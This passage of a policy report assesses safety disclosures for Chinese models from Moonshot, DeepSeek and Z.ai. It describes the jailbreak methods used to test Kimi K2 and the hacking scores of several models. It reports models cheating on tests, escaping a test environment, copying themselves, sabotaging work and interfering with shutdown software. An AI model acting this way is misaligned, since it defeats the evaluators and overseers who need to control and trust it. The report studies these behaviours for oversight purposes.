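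Irregular later reported on this behaviour as a risk in itself. In tests separate from Irregular's attack scenarios, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model broke the rules to reach some of its results. Six weeks before Irregular published its findings, TC260 had listed much the same behaviour among the risks inherent in AI models in version 3.0 of its framework. Z.ai already had the tools to detect attempts at this behaviour in its own tests, and could have published a count of them with little extra work.

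## Moonshot's Kimi reports and the cyber training data removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published a broad set of misuse tests for Kimi K2 in July 2025, then launched two stronger models, K2.5 and K3, without safety results. In October 2026 it removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data and published hacking scores with and without the removal. The scores show that K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill. Alibaba described similar filtering for Qwen4-Max three weeks later but gave no such scores.

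### K2's misuse tests

Moonshot's January 2025 report on its reasoning model k1.5 covers mathematics, programming and images. It includes no safety results, so it is at step 0 of the disclosure scale.

The K2 technical report followed in July 2025 and has a section on red-teaming. Moonshot used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that writes hostile requests and analyses the answers. It tested K2 alongside three other open Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. People also reviewed the answers, and each set of tests had a single reviewer to keep the standard consistent.

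The requests came in a plain form and four altered forms. Base64 encoded the text as a string of letters and digits. Prompt injection added instructions meant to override the model's own. In an iterative jailbreak, the tool repeatedly rewrote a request to try to find a version that worked. Crescendo began with harmless questions and moved towards the harmful one over a conversation.

The table gives the percentage of K2's answers that passed for plain requests and for the two disguises that worked best overall.

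| Category | Examples of topics | Plain request | Iterative jailbreak | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Hate speech, self-harm, sexual content | 98.0 | 92.2 | 64.7 |
| Crime | Chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, drugs, copyright violations | 100 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| Misinformation | Disinformation, unsafe advice, political opinions | 97.3 | 64.0 | 85.7 |
| Privacy | Exposure of personal data | 100 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
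| Security | Malicious code, extraction of hidden instructions | 77.8 | 43.9 | 68.3 |

Moonshot published some unflattering results. Under the iterative jailbreak, K2 had the lowest pass rate of the four models on privacy and tied with DeepSeek-R1 for the lowest on security, where Qwen3 passed 78% of tests. K2 had the highest pass rate on crime, at 57.6%, compared with 53% for Qwen3, 26% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for DeepSeek-V3.

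These percentages are based on few prompts. Moonshot wrote three prompts per topic for each attack method, or six where the tool worked in both English and Chinese. The crime category has eleven topics, so it had at most 66 prompts per method. Under the iterative jailbreak, K2's score matches 38 passes out of 66 and Qwen3's matches 35, so K2 led by three prompts.

Chemical and biological weapons were one of the eleven topics, so they probably account for about six of those prompts. The report gives no separate figure for them, so readers can't tell whether any of K2's 28 failures involved these weapons or whether all were on less serious topics such as film piracy.

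Moonshot cautioned that a request can lose its meaning after several rewrites, in which case a pass may show only that the model was confused. It also noted that human review is partly subjective and that some of the tests suit agents with tools better than a chatbot.

The report reaches step 2 because it gives results for misuse and jailbreaks, but refusal rates for weapons requests are not enough for step 3.

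TC260's first framework was ten months old by then and could have encouraged Moonshot to run the tests, but it probably did not shape what the tests covered, because the topics came from Promptfoo's ready-made list. That list includes checks a business might want before putting a chatbot on its website, such as whether the chatbot recommends a competitor.

### K2.5 and the missing safety evaluation

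Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, in November 2025. CAISI tested the model on two hacking benchmarks and measured how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) came out on 2 February 2026, four and a half months after Framework 2.0, and covers training methods and benchmark results. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot published no safety evaluation with the model. The independent evaluation tested K2.5 for weapons misuse, hacking, misaligned behaviour, political censorship, bias and general harmlessness, both as a chatbot and as an agent with tools.

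The weapons tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. K2.5 had about as much dual-use knowledge as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but refused far fewer weapons-related requests. The researchers concluded that K2.5 might help malicious people make weapons. Moonshot's tests of K2 could not have supported that conclusion, because they measured refusals but not knowledge.

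K2.5 was competitive on hacking tasks, but the researchers did not find that it could discover and exploit flaws on its own as well as the best models. They were more worried about its ability to sabotage work and its tendency to copy itself, though it did not appear to have long-term malicious goals. TC260's Framework 2.0 had named self-copying as a danger, but Moonshot's report left it out, and outside researchers were now publishing evidence on it.

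The researchers, who had no part in building the model, called their assessment preliminary, but it covered far more of frontier risk than anything Moonshot had published.

The K2.5 report drops the section on safety results, which moves Moonshot from step 2 back to step 0. The company must have had the means to test K2.5, since it had tested K2 seven months earlier with a free tool and some reviewers. Framework 2.0 had also been out long enough to influence the report under the three-month rule, though not under a six-month rule. If the framework encouraged Moonshot to publish safety results, the effect was too weak to make the company keep the section.

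### What Moonshot published about K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), contains dozens of scores for programming, office work, reasoning and vision, but no safety results.

One limitation in the post comes close to loss of control. Moonshot warned of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it encounters a minor problem or an unclear instruction. The company attributed this to training on long, difficult tasks and advised users to give the model stricter written limits. It did not say how often the problem occurred or whether such limits worked.

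The warning soon looked relevant. K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a closed test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

K3's model card has no safety results either, although it reports some refusals by other companies' models. Moonshot's internal programming test includes security tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks, and Claude Fable 5 refused one and passed 13 to a fallback model. These figures help readers interpret the competitors' programming scores, but the card gives no refusal figure for K3.

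The launch post and the model card are both at step 0. The technical report is harder to place. Moonshot released it with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis's study notes on the 47-page report, lists a "cyber-capability evaluation" among the report's results but doesn't say whether Moonshot or an outside tester ran it. If Moonshot ran it and discussed the possible harm, the report would reach step 3.

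### What the British and American governments found

The fullest early evidence of K3's hacking skill came from the British and American governments. On 23 July, four days before the promised release of the weights, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on ExploitBench and the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, both of which had also been used to test GLM-5.2.

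| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks on which the model could run any code it chose | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench. K3 scored far below that average. It also failed to run code of its own choosing, which matters because an attacker who can do that can take over a target.

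K3 was still a clear advance on GLM-5.2. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way into the network. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would probably be harder.

UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their full skill, so this finding doesn't show how K3's refusals compare with theirs. The institutes ran only some of their tests on K3 and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

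The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of K3 for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model had done as of the end of 2025. It kept track of credentials and systems through repeated setbacks, whereas GLM-5.2 had tended to lose track. K3 did not complete any of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve open-ended research into flaws in real software.

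The launch post and model card included none of this. Kimi K3's lag behind the best closed models offered limited reassurance. AISI warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Another laboratory later included K3 in a much larger safety test than Moonshot's test of K2. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a model family unrelated to Kimi K2, describes 88 English-language safety tasks with 16,458 scored answers from each model. The team also tested K3 as an agent on 311 tasks, including openly malicious requests and attacks hidden in material the agent reads. An AI judge graded all the chat answers, so a developer can run a test this large without many human reviewers.

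### The data Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer improves a model's skills and behaviour. Moonshot made the model available in its own products immediately and promised to release the weights by 4 November.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the launch post's cybersecurity section in detail. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the exercises the model practised on. The company removed both for the open release but kept the general programming tasks.

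Moonshot then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many servers' operating systems. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to write an exploit that could run any code with the software's usual protections switched on.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% |
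| K3.1 Pro with the security data kept | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The middle row makes this comparison unusually informative. If Moonshot had published only the scores of K3 and the released model, readers would have seen a large rise and no sign of restraint. The version that kept the data shows roughly what would have happened without the removal:

- gain without the removal: 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points
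- gain in the released model: 81.0 − 33.3 = 47.7 points
- effect of the removal: 90.5 − 81.0 = 9.5 points

Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The same result sounds more favourable when described as a doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That increase matters less to an attacker, who may need only one exploit to work.

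Removing the data may also have had less effect than it appears. Constantin gives a fourth score from the same test, 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 7 for K3, 19 for the version with the data, 17 for the released model and 18 for DeepSeek's. A larger test could give the same percentages, but if there were only 21 tasks, the released model completed just two fewer than the version with the data, which could easily be chance. The rise from 7 to 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

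The absolute scores are hard to compare with those from the government tests. K3 failed to run code of its choosing in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, yet it solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, all of which require doing so. Moonshot's test is therefore probably easier, perhaps because of the software it covers or the help it provides. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% doesn't mean it would take over four out of five real targets.

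The scores also don't measure how long the reduction would last. Someone with the weights could train the model on security material again, and the accounts of the launch mention no test of how quickly it would regain its skill.

### Moonshot's reasons and the risks it left out

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It also said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models public for at least three months. Moonshot believes that hacking skill should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

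This is a clearer release principle than Z.ai gave for GLM-5.3, but it sets no fixed limit. As closed models improve, Moonshot can release more dangerous open ones and still say that it hasn't extended the frontier. The principle is also a poor guide to actual harm. Most attackers don't have access to the best closed models without safeguards, so an open model that trails those models can still give many people a skill they lacked.

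By Moonshot's own figures, removing the cyber training data changed K3.1 Pro's place among open models. The released version scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which the version trained on that data would have beaten. If the test had 21 tasks, each margin is one task.

The accounts of the launch post describe safety measures and tests for hacking only. They mention no test for biological risk, although the independent evaluation of K2.5, an earlier Kimi model, had found that it combined relevant knowledge with few refusals. They also mention no test for loss of control, although Moonshot had warned in July that K3 could make decisions its users did not expect, and K3 had since escaped a test environment. The company did promote K3.1 Pro's ability to work alone for long periods, citing its improvement of a simulation of human walking over 167 rounds of work.

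### Ratings and timing

| Document | Date | Safety or hacking results | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1.5 technical report | January 2025 | None | 0 |
| K2 technical report | July 2025 | Misuse and jailbreak tests in five categories | 2 |
| K2 Thinking launch documents | November 2025 | Not rated | Not rated |
| K2.5 technical report | February 2026 | None | 0 |
| K3 launch post and model card | July 2026 | None | 0 |
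| K3 technical report | July 2026 | A cyber evaluation of unclear origin | Not rated |
| K3.1 Pro launch post | October 2026 | A hacking test with and without the data removal | 4 |

K3.1 Pro reaches step 4 because Moonshot measured a dangerous skill, changed the model before releasing it, and justified the release by comparing the model's hacking ability with that of other models. A stricter reader could choose step 3, since Moonshot did not name a score that would have made it withhold the weights.

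Xi's speech came three months and six days before the launch, so it could have influenced the launch post under the three-month rule, but not under a six-month one. Moonshot also had to remove the data before the affected training, which leaves even less time for the speech to have prompted the decision. Framework 3.0 came too late, as did the draft export controls on AI hacking tools that China published a week before the launch. Moonshot's reported reasons concern the state of the technology and the needs of defenders, and none refers to official guidance.

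Outsiders who have the weights of K3.1 Pro can test how well it hacks, but they would also need the version trained on the removed cyber data to test how the removal affected that ability.

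## DeepSeek's reports and its December 2026 risk policy

DeepSeek's main technical reports contain almost no safety results. The exception is the second version of its paper on R1, which went through peer review at *Nature*. In late 2026 the company paid an outside organisation to test one of its models for frontier risks, and on 3 December it published a policy on when it will release open weights. If DeepSeek follows that policy, its future model cards will include safety results that its main technical reports have lacked.

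### V2, V3 and the first R1 paper

In January 2024, eight months before TC260's first framework, DeepSeek published safety tests of its first large language model. The V2 report that followed in May describes safety training but includes no safety tests. About 300,000 of the 1.5 million examples that DeepSeek used for fine-tuning dealt with safety, and a separate model scored the safety of V2's answers at a later stage of training. Because the report doesn't show how the model behaved after this training, it is at step 0 of the disclosure scale.

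The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) came out the same week DeepSeek signed the AI Safety Commitments. It compares V3 with other models on general knowledge, programming, mathematics and Chinese, and presents it as the best open model and a competitor to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its only safety score measures how well V3 judged which of two answers was safer, much like the reward-model test in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 report. The score doesn't measure the safety of V3's own answers, so this report is also at step 0.

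The first paper on R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, followed in January 2025. DeepSeek wrote that it had trained R1 to be harmless as well as helpful, and that this training made R1 refuse so many questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge that it scored lower than V3. This result shows that the training changed R1's behaviour, but the paper doesn't show whether R1 refused the right questions. The paper is also at step 0.

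### The version of the R1 paper in *Nature*

*Nature* published a new version of the paper on 17 September 2025, with the 12-page safety report. DeepSeek had tested R1 on public safety benchmarks, on more than 1,000 questions of its own, in dozens of languages and against jailbreaks. According to tech360.tv, some of the red-teaming followed a framework from Anthropic. The site also quotes Fang Liang of China's AI Industry Alliance, the body behind the AI Safety Commitments, as saying the paper gave more "granular" details of DeepSeek's testing.

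DeepSeek tested R1 both on its own and with the "risk control system" that surrounds its chatbot. The system first checks a conversation against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3, which judges whether the answer is safe to show.

R1 and V3 scored slightly above average in a comparison with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models*. But DeepSeek rated R1 "relatively unsafe" without the extra risk controls. Jailbreaks made every model in the comparison give more harmful answers, and the open models were the most vulnerable. DeepSeek also warned that better reasoning could make a dangerous plan, such as one for making explosives, more practical.

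The version people can download is the "relatively unsafe" one, because the keyword list and the second model run on DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek was candid to publish this, but did so eight months after releasing the weights.

The *Nature* version reaches step 2. Its tests measure how often R1 gave harmful answers, not how much those answers would help an attacker. According to tech360.tv, DeepSeek had already evaluated its models for "frontier risks" by then, so it had apparently done step 3 work without including it in the paper.

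TC260's Framework 2.0 came out only two days before the paper, too late to have prompted the safety report. *Nature* had received the manuscript in February and accepted it in July, so the report was finished before the framework came out. *Nature*'s editors gave a better explanation in an accompanying editorial. They wrote that the referees had noticed a lack of information about safety tests, and that DeepSeek added a section on them in response.

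The two versions are useful to compare because they cover the same model from the same company. DeepSeek alone decided what to publish in January and included no safety results. By September, referees had asked for some. Framework 1.0 and the December pledge can't easily explain the difference, because both were already in place when DeepSeek wrote the first version. DeepSeek deserves some credit for submitting the paper to a journal, which few AI companies do with their main models.

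### V3.2 and V4

The effect of peer review did not last. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report of December 2025, is at step 0. It has no safety results, although DeepSeek could have reused the tests from the *Nature* paper with little extra work. It reports that V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5 on reasoning tests. It also lists three limitations, all of which concern the model's usefulness rather than misuse: narrower knowledge than the leading closed models, longer answers for the same quality, and weaker performance on complex tasks.

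V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, followed in the first half of 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has sections on the model's design, training and computing systems, and on tests of Chinese writing, search, office work and programming. It has no section on safety, so it is at step 0.

Neither weak capability nor lack of time explains that gap well. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was only three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, and V4 performed close to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in the company's internal programming tests. Framework 2.0 was more than six months old when V4 appeared, so it could have influenced the report under either the three-month or the six-month rule.

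### Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro

DeepSeek then hired Concordia AI to test V4 Pro 0813, an August update of the larger V4 model. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them through the model's API and interpreted the results. Its report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), came out in late November. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the results. DeepSeek had no power to review, revise or veto the findings.

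The tests covered hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor from April and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open model and the best closed model in all five areas.

The model could help users find and exploit software flaws, but could not independently carry out a complete attack on a live target. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks. It might help people without the right training with certain tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed or interpreting a protein sequence. Its chemistry knowledge was substantial, though weaker on hazardous compounds than that of the best models in the comparison.

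The model was worse than its predecessor at covertly manipulating people, because its attempts were easier to spot. It also avoided persuasion on harmful topics more often than its predecessor, but still clearly less often than the other models.

The model's safeguards were a bigger concern than its capabilities. When Concordia AI used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. External guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Downloaded copies lack those guardrails, so the model could be easier to misuse than its rivals even if it is less capable.

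Concordia AI warned that the model often recognised well-known tests of loss of control. It also sometimes looked for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Either behaviour could distort a score, and TC260 had described both in its third framework two months earlier. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covers separate tests from autumn 2026, in which Concordia AI and the Beijing group Fangcun AI found that recent DeepSeek models sometimes interfered with software meant to shut them down.

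| Document | Date | Safety results | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 technical report | May 2024 | None | 0 |
| V3 technical report | December 2024 | None for the model's own answers | 0 |
| First R1 paper | January 2025 | None | 0 |
| R1 paper in *Nature* | September 2025 | Misuse and jailbreak tests | 2 |
| V3.2 technical report | December 2025 | None | 0 |
| V4 technical report | First half of 2026 | None | 0 |
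| V4 Pro 0813 and V4.1 Flash launch documents | August and October 2026 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Concordia AI's report on V4 Pro 0813 | November 2026 | Dangerous-capability tests in five areas | 3, if a commissioned report counts |

Concordia AI's report can't reach step 4 because it appeared more than three months after the model it describes. DeepSeek paid for the report, which is a form of disclosure, but did not write it.

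### How the December 2026 policy works

DeepSeek published its "AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" a week after Concordia AI's report. The 12-page document summarises the framework the company uses internally. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), DeepSeek begins by pointing to growing evidence that leading AI models may be capable of causing large-scale harm.

The policy covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. This list closely matches the one in European Union rules. The policy leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, although TC260 has warned about nuclear weapons since 2024 and Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max to guard against both.

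In each area, DeepSeek first measures what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. As an example, 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so from one that is also inclined to. A lack of inclination is less reassuring in an open-weight model, because users can retrain it.

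The answer to the third question depends on how people get the model, because the filters on DeepSeek's own service aren't included with the open weights. DeepSeek therefore approves the hosted service and the open weights separately, and tests every model it is considering for open release in all four areas without the filters.

The model in those tests is closer to what an attacker would have, but it still has its refusal training. The accounts of the policy don't mention any test of a copy with that training removed.

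DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers in each risk area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that the model's overall benchmark ranking does not affect its tier. A model that is mediocre at most things may still be the best available at hacking.

| Tier | How the model compares in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
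|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters and committee approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, recorded internally, and committee approval |

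DeepSeek takes its categories of red line from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A red line is a level of risk that developers should not cross. Concordia AI wrote the framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its first version, from July 2025, pairs red lines with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings that a model may be approaching a red line.

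For each possible harm, the company's assessors record how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain they are and why. They also estimate how much the new model would add to the existing risk, and the resulting total. At L2, DeepSeek favours safeguards that still work after release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which a download doesn't undo. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

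A new ethics committee makes the final decision on L2 and L3 weights. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee may also invite outside experts.

### One model through the three tiers

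Suppose Lotus, the invented company from the disclosure scale, adopts DeepSeek's policy for its next model, Lotus-3. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a more dangerous skill.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Strongest frontier model | Lotus-3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 55 | 80 | 60 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 70 | 85 | 65 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 50 | 52 | L3 |
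| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 28 | L1 |

Lotus wants to launch a chatbot first. It tests Lotus-3 with the filters on, finds that they block nearly all attempts at misuse, and approves the service. That approval doesn't cover releasing the weights, so the team switches off the filters and tests the model again.

Lotus-3 is now better at hacking than any other candidate for open release, though it is well behind the frontier. The team removes some attack material from its training, writes a red-line analysis and considers giving security companies early access. The committee could then approve releasing the weights if the model was not in a higher tier for any other risk.

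Manipulation is harder because Lotus-3 is above the frontier. Suppose the red line is a model that can run thousands of convincing fake accounts for months without human help. Lotus-3 can do this for a day before the accounts start to contradict each other. The team decides that a day is far enough from several months, records its reasoning and asks the committee to approve the release. A more cautious team might refuse given the same result, because a propagandist could correct the accounts every morning.

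If the committee says no, Lotus could retrain the model until its manipulation score falls to 48. That would put the model at L2, where Lotus would no longer have to show a safety margin to release the weights.

The invented scores make the tiers look more exact than they are. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so its staff would have to decide which tests to use and what to do if two tests gave conflicting results.

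### What DeepSeek has to publish

DeepSeek promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. Much of the required content is routine, such as the model's size, licence, intended uses and training data. The new requirement is a statement that DeepSeek has assessed the model under the policy. The statement must name the risks covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why DeepSeek decided to release the model.

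The V4 report would not have met this requirement, which goes further than anything TC260 has asked of developers. A model card that met the requirement in full would reach step 4, because it would contain frontier-risk results and tie the release to them.

However, DeepSeek could write in a summary only that it had tested a model in all four areas, found no unacceptable risk and therefore released the weights. Like Alibaba's statements about Qwen4-Max, that would earn a 0 on the strict rating. A useful summary would at least give the tier in each area, the models DeepSeek used for comparison and the main scores.

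DeepSeek has promised less openness about the most dangerous models. At L3 it must record the safety margin internally, but it doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis, as ChinaTechNews points out. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a pathogen would be dangerous. But DeepSeek could publish the size of the margin and how it was measured without those details. Otherwise, the public would have to take the company's word about the models where a mistake would do the most harm.

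The policy's treatment of licences is also puzzling. 程 reports that DeepSeek's licence and terms of use are meant to cover the harms in all four areas. Yet DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use them for almost anything. To cover those harms, DeepSeek would have to change the licence or add separate terms.

### Who checks

DeepSeek requires the teams that test a model to be independent of those that manage its release, which should make it harder for a product manager with a deadline to influence a test result. The ethics committee at the top is less independent. It includes people from the product, operations and model teams, and all its regular members appear to be employees, so they would be judging a model that their colleagues had spent months building.

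The accounts of the policy mention no outside body that must test a model before release or could block its release. DeepSeek may invite experts to the committee and will report outside tests in its model cards, but it need not commission any. It also promises to monitor public reports about its models after release and to accept complaints, though for open-weight models this feedback can only help with the next model.

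Concordia AI is the closest thing DeepSeek has to an independent check. Its terms for testing V4 Pro 0813 were good, and it published findings that were awkward for its client. But it also helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines and may hope for more work from the company. A second tester with no part in the framework would be more likely to notice a misplaced red line.

刘 doubts whether companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek's record gives some grounds for that doubt. It promised in December 2024 to be open about its models' risks, but its reports on V3.2 and V4 contained no safety results. The new policy is more specific, so a failure to follow it would at least be easier to see. For example, anyone who downloaded a model could notice a missing statement in its model card.

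### What happens when other models improve

Because DeepSeek sets its tiers by comparing models with one another, a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose Lotus waits six months. Meanwhile, another company releases open weights that score 62 for hacking, and the best frontier model reaches 60 for manipulation. Lotus-3 still scores 60 for hacking and 52 for manipulation, but it has dropped from L2 to L1 for hacking and from L3 to L2 for manipulation, so Lotus can release the same weights under easier conditions.

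There is a good argument for this. If a stronger hacking model is already free to download, keeping Lotus-3 closed barely hinders attackers and deprives defenders and researchers of a useful tool. A fixed limit would also become pointless once every rival had passed it.

The argument works for a single release but not for a whole industry. If every developer only had to stay just below the strongest open model, one careless release would relax the standard for the others. DeepSeek could also relax it for itself, because once it had released an L2 model, a slightly weaker successor would count as L1 unless DeepSeek left its own models out of the comparison. Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier of hacking skill has a similar weakness.

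DeepSeek's red lines could correct for this because they concern the harm a model might do, not its rank. The estimate of total risk could also correct for it. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards, so a model that ranks below a very dangerous open rival would not need one, however dangerous it was.

The L3 threshold also depends on which frontier models DeepSeek uses for comparison. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is available only to selected users, is much better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. If DeepSeek counts such restricted models, few of its own will reach L3 for hacking. If it counts only models that any customer can use, the threshold may be lower and the policy stricter. ChinaTechNews describes the comparison group as leading closed models available through a programming interface, which leaves it unclear whether restricted models count.

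The policy would probably not have held back V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI found the model weaker than the best open model in every area, which would put it at L1 in each. It is less clear whether the policy would have held back V4.1 Flash, released in October. That model solved more tasks in Moonshot's hacking test than the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it might have been L2 for cyberattack. DeepSeek's next large model could well be the first to need the committee's approval. On 6 December the policy was three days old, and there had been no later release to judge it by.

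## How many Chinese releases come with safety results

The documents covered so far are for the best-known models of four companies. Those models get the most attention from customers and foreign testers, so developers have more reason to publish safety results for them than for lesser-known releases. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, made a much wider count in October 2026 and found safety results for about one in 28 Chinese releases.

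### The SemiAnalysis count

The count comes from SemiAnalysis's report *Beijing will not pace the frontier* and covers 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) lists the nine developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun.

SemiAnalysis counted a release as having a disclosure only if it could tie a specific published result to that model. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *研究公司称中国AI开发商只为一小部分模型公布安全测试结果* (2026), tests of harmful answers, jailbreak resistance and privacy qualified, but a general statement that a model had gone through safety training or testing did not. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), from the Russian security news site SecurityLab, also lists refusals and dangerous capabilities as qualifying subjects. The rule therefore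 falls roughly between steps 0 and 1 of the disclosure scale.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A matched result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A matched result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| A matched result, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| Neither a matched result nor listed as having no disclosure | 13 | 1.5% |
| No disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The first three rows add up to the 31 releases (3.6%) reported in the headlines. The rows of six and 13 are what remains after subtracting the published figures, and the press accounts explain neither. The 13 are probably releases whose developers published real results without making clear which version they had tested. Releases with only a vague statement about safety would not be among them, because SemiAnalysis did not count that as disclosure. Including all 13 would raise the share only to 5.1%.

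The 16 late safety results appeared a median of 42 days after the model, and the slowest took 349 days. Thousands of people may have copied an open-weight model within six weeks. Some developers may have run their tests before launch and been slow to write them up, but anyone deciding whether to download the model on the first day would still have had no safety results to read.

Few of the results concern frontier risk. SecurityLab reports that only four of the nine launch-day documents described the model's behaviour, and that only three documents reported tests of its capabilities in cyberattack or biology. It is unclear whether those three are among the nine or among all 31. If each covers one model, they amount to about one release in 290. GLM-5.3 came closest to a full assessment. Lianhe Zaobao reports that SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published dangerous-capability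 results covering all three of cyberattack, biology and loss of control for a frontier text model. DeepSeek's risk policy and the tests it commissioned from Concordia AI both came after the count closed.

SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some of their main models, but nobody has applied SemiAnalysis's rules to all of their small models. Their share would almost certainly be higher than 3.6%, though it could be well below 100%.

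### Why a five-year total hides a change

The 3.6% figure combines releases from before and after Beijing's first signal, so the rate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Suppose 400 of the 857 releases came out before the first framework in September 2024 and 457 came out after it. The table gives three invented ways of dividing the 31 results between the two periods.

| Invented case | Before the framework | After the framework |
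|---|---|---|
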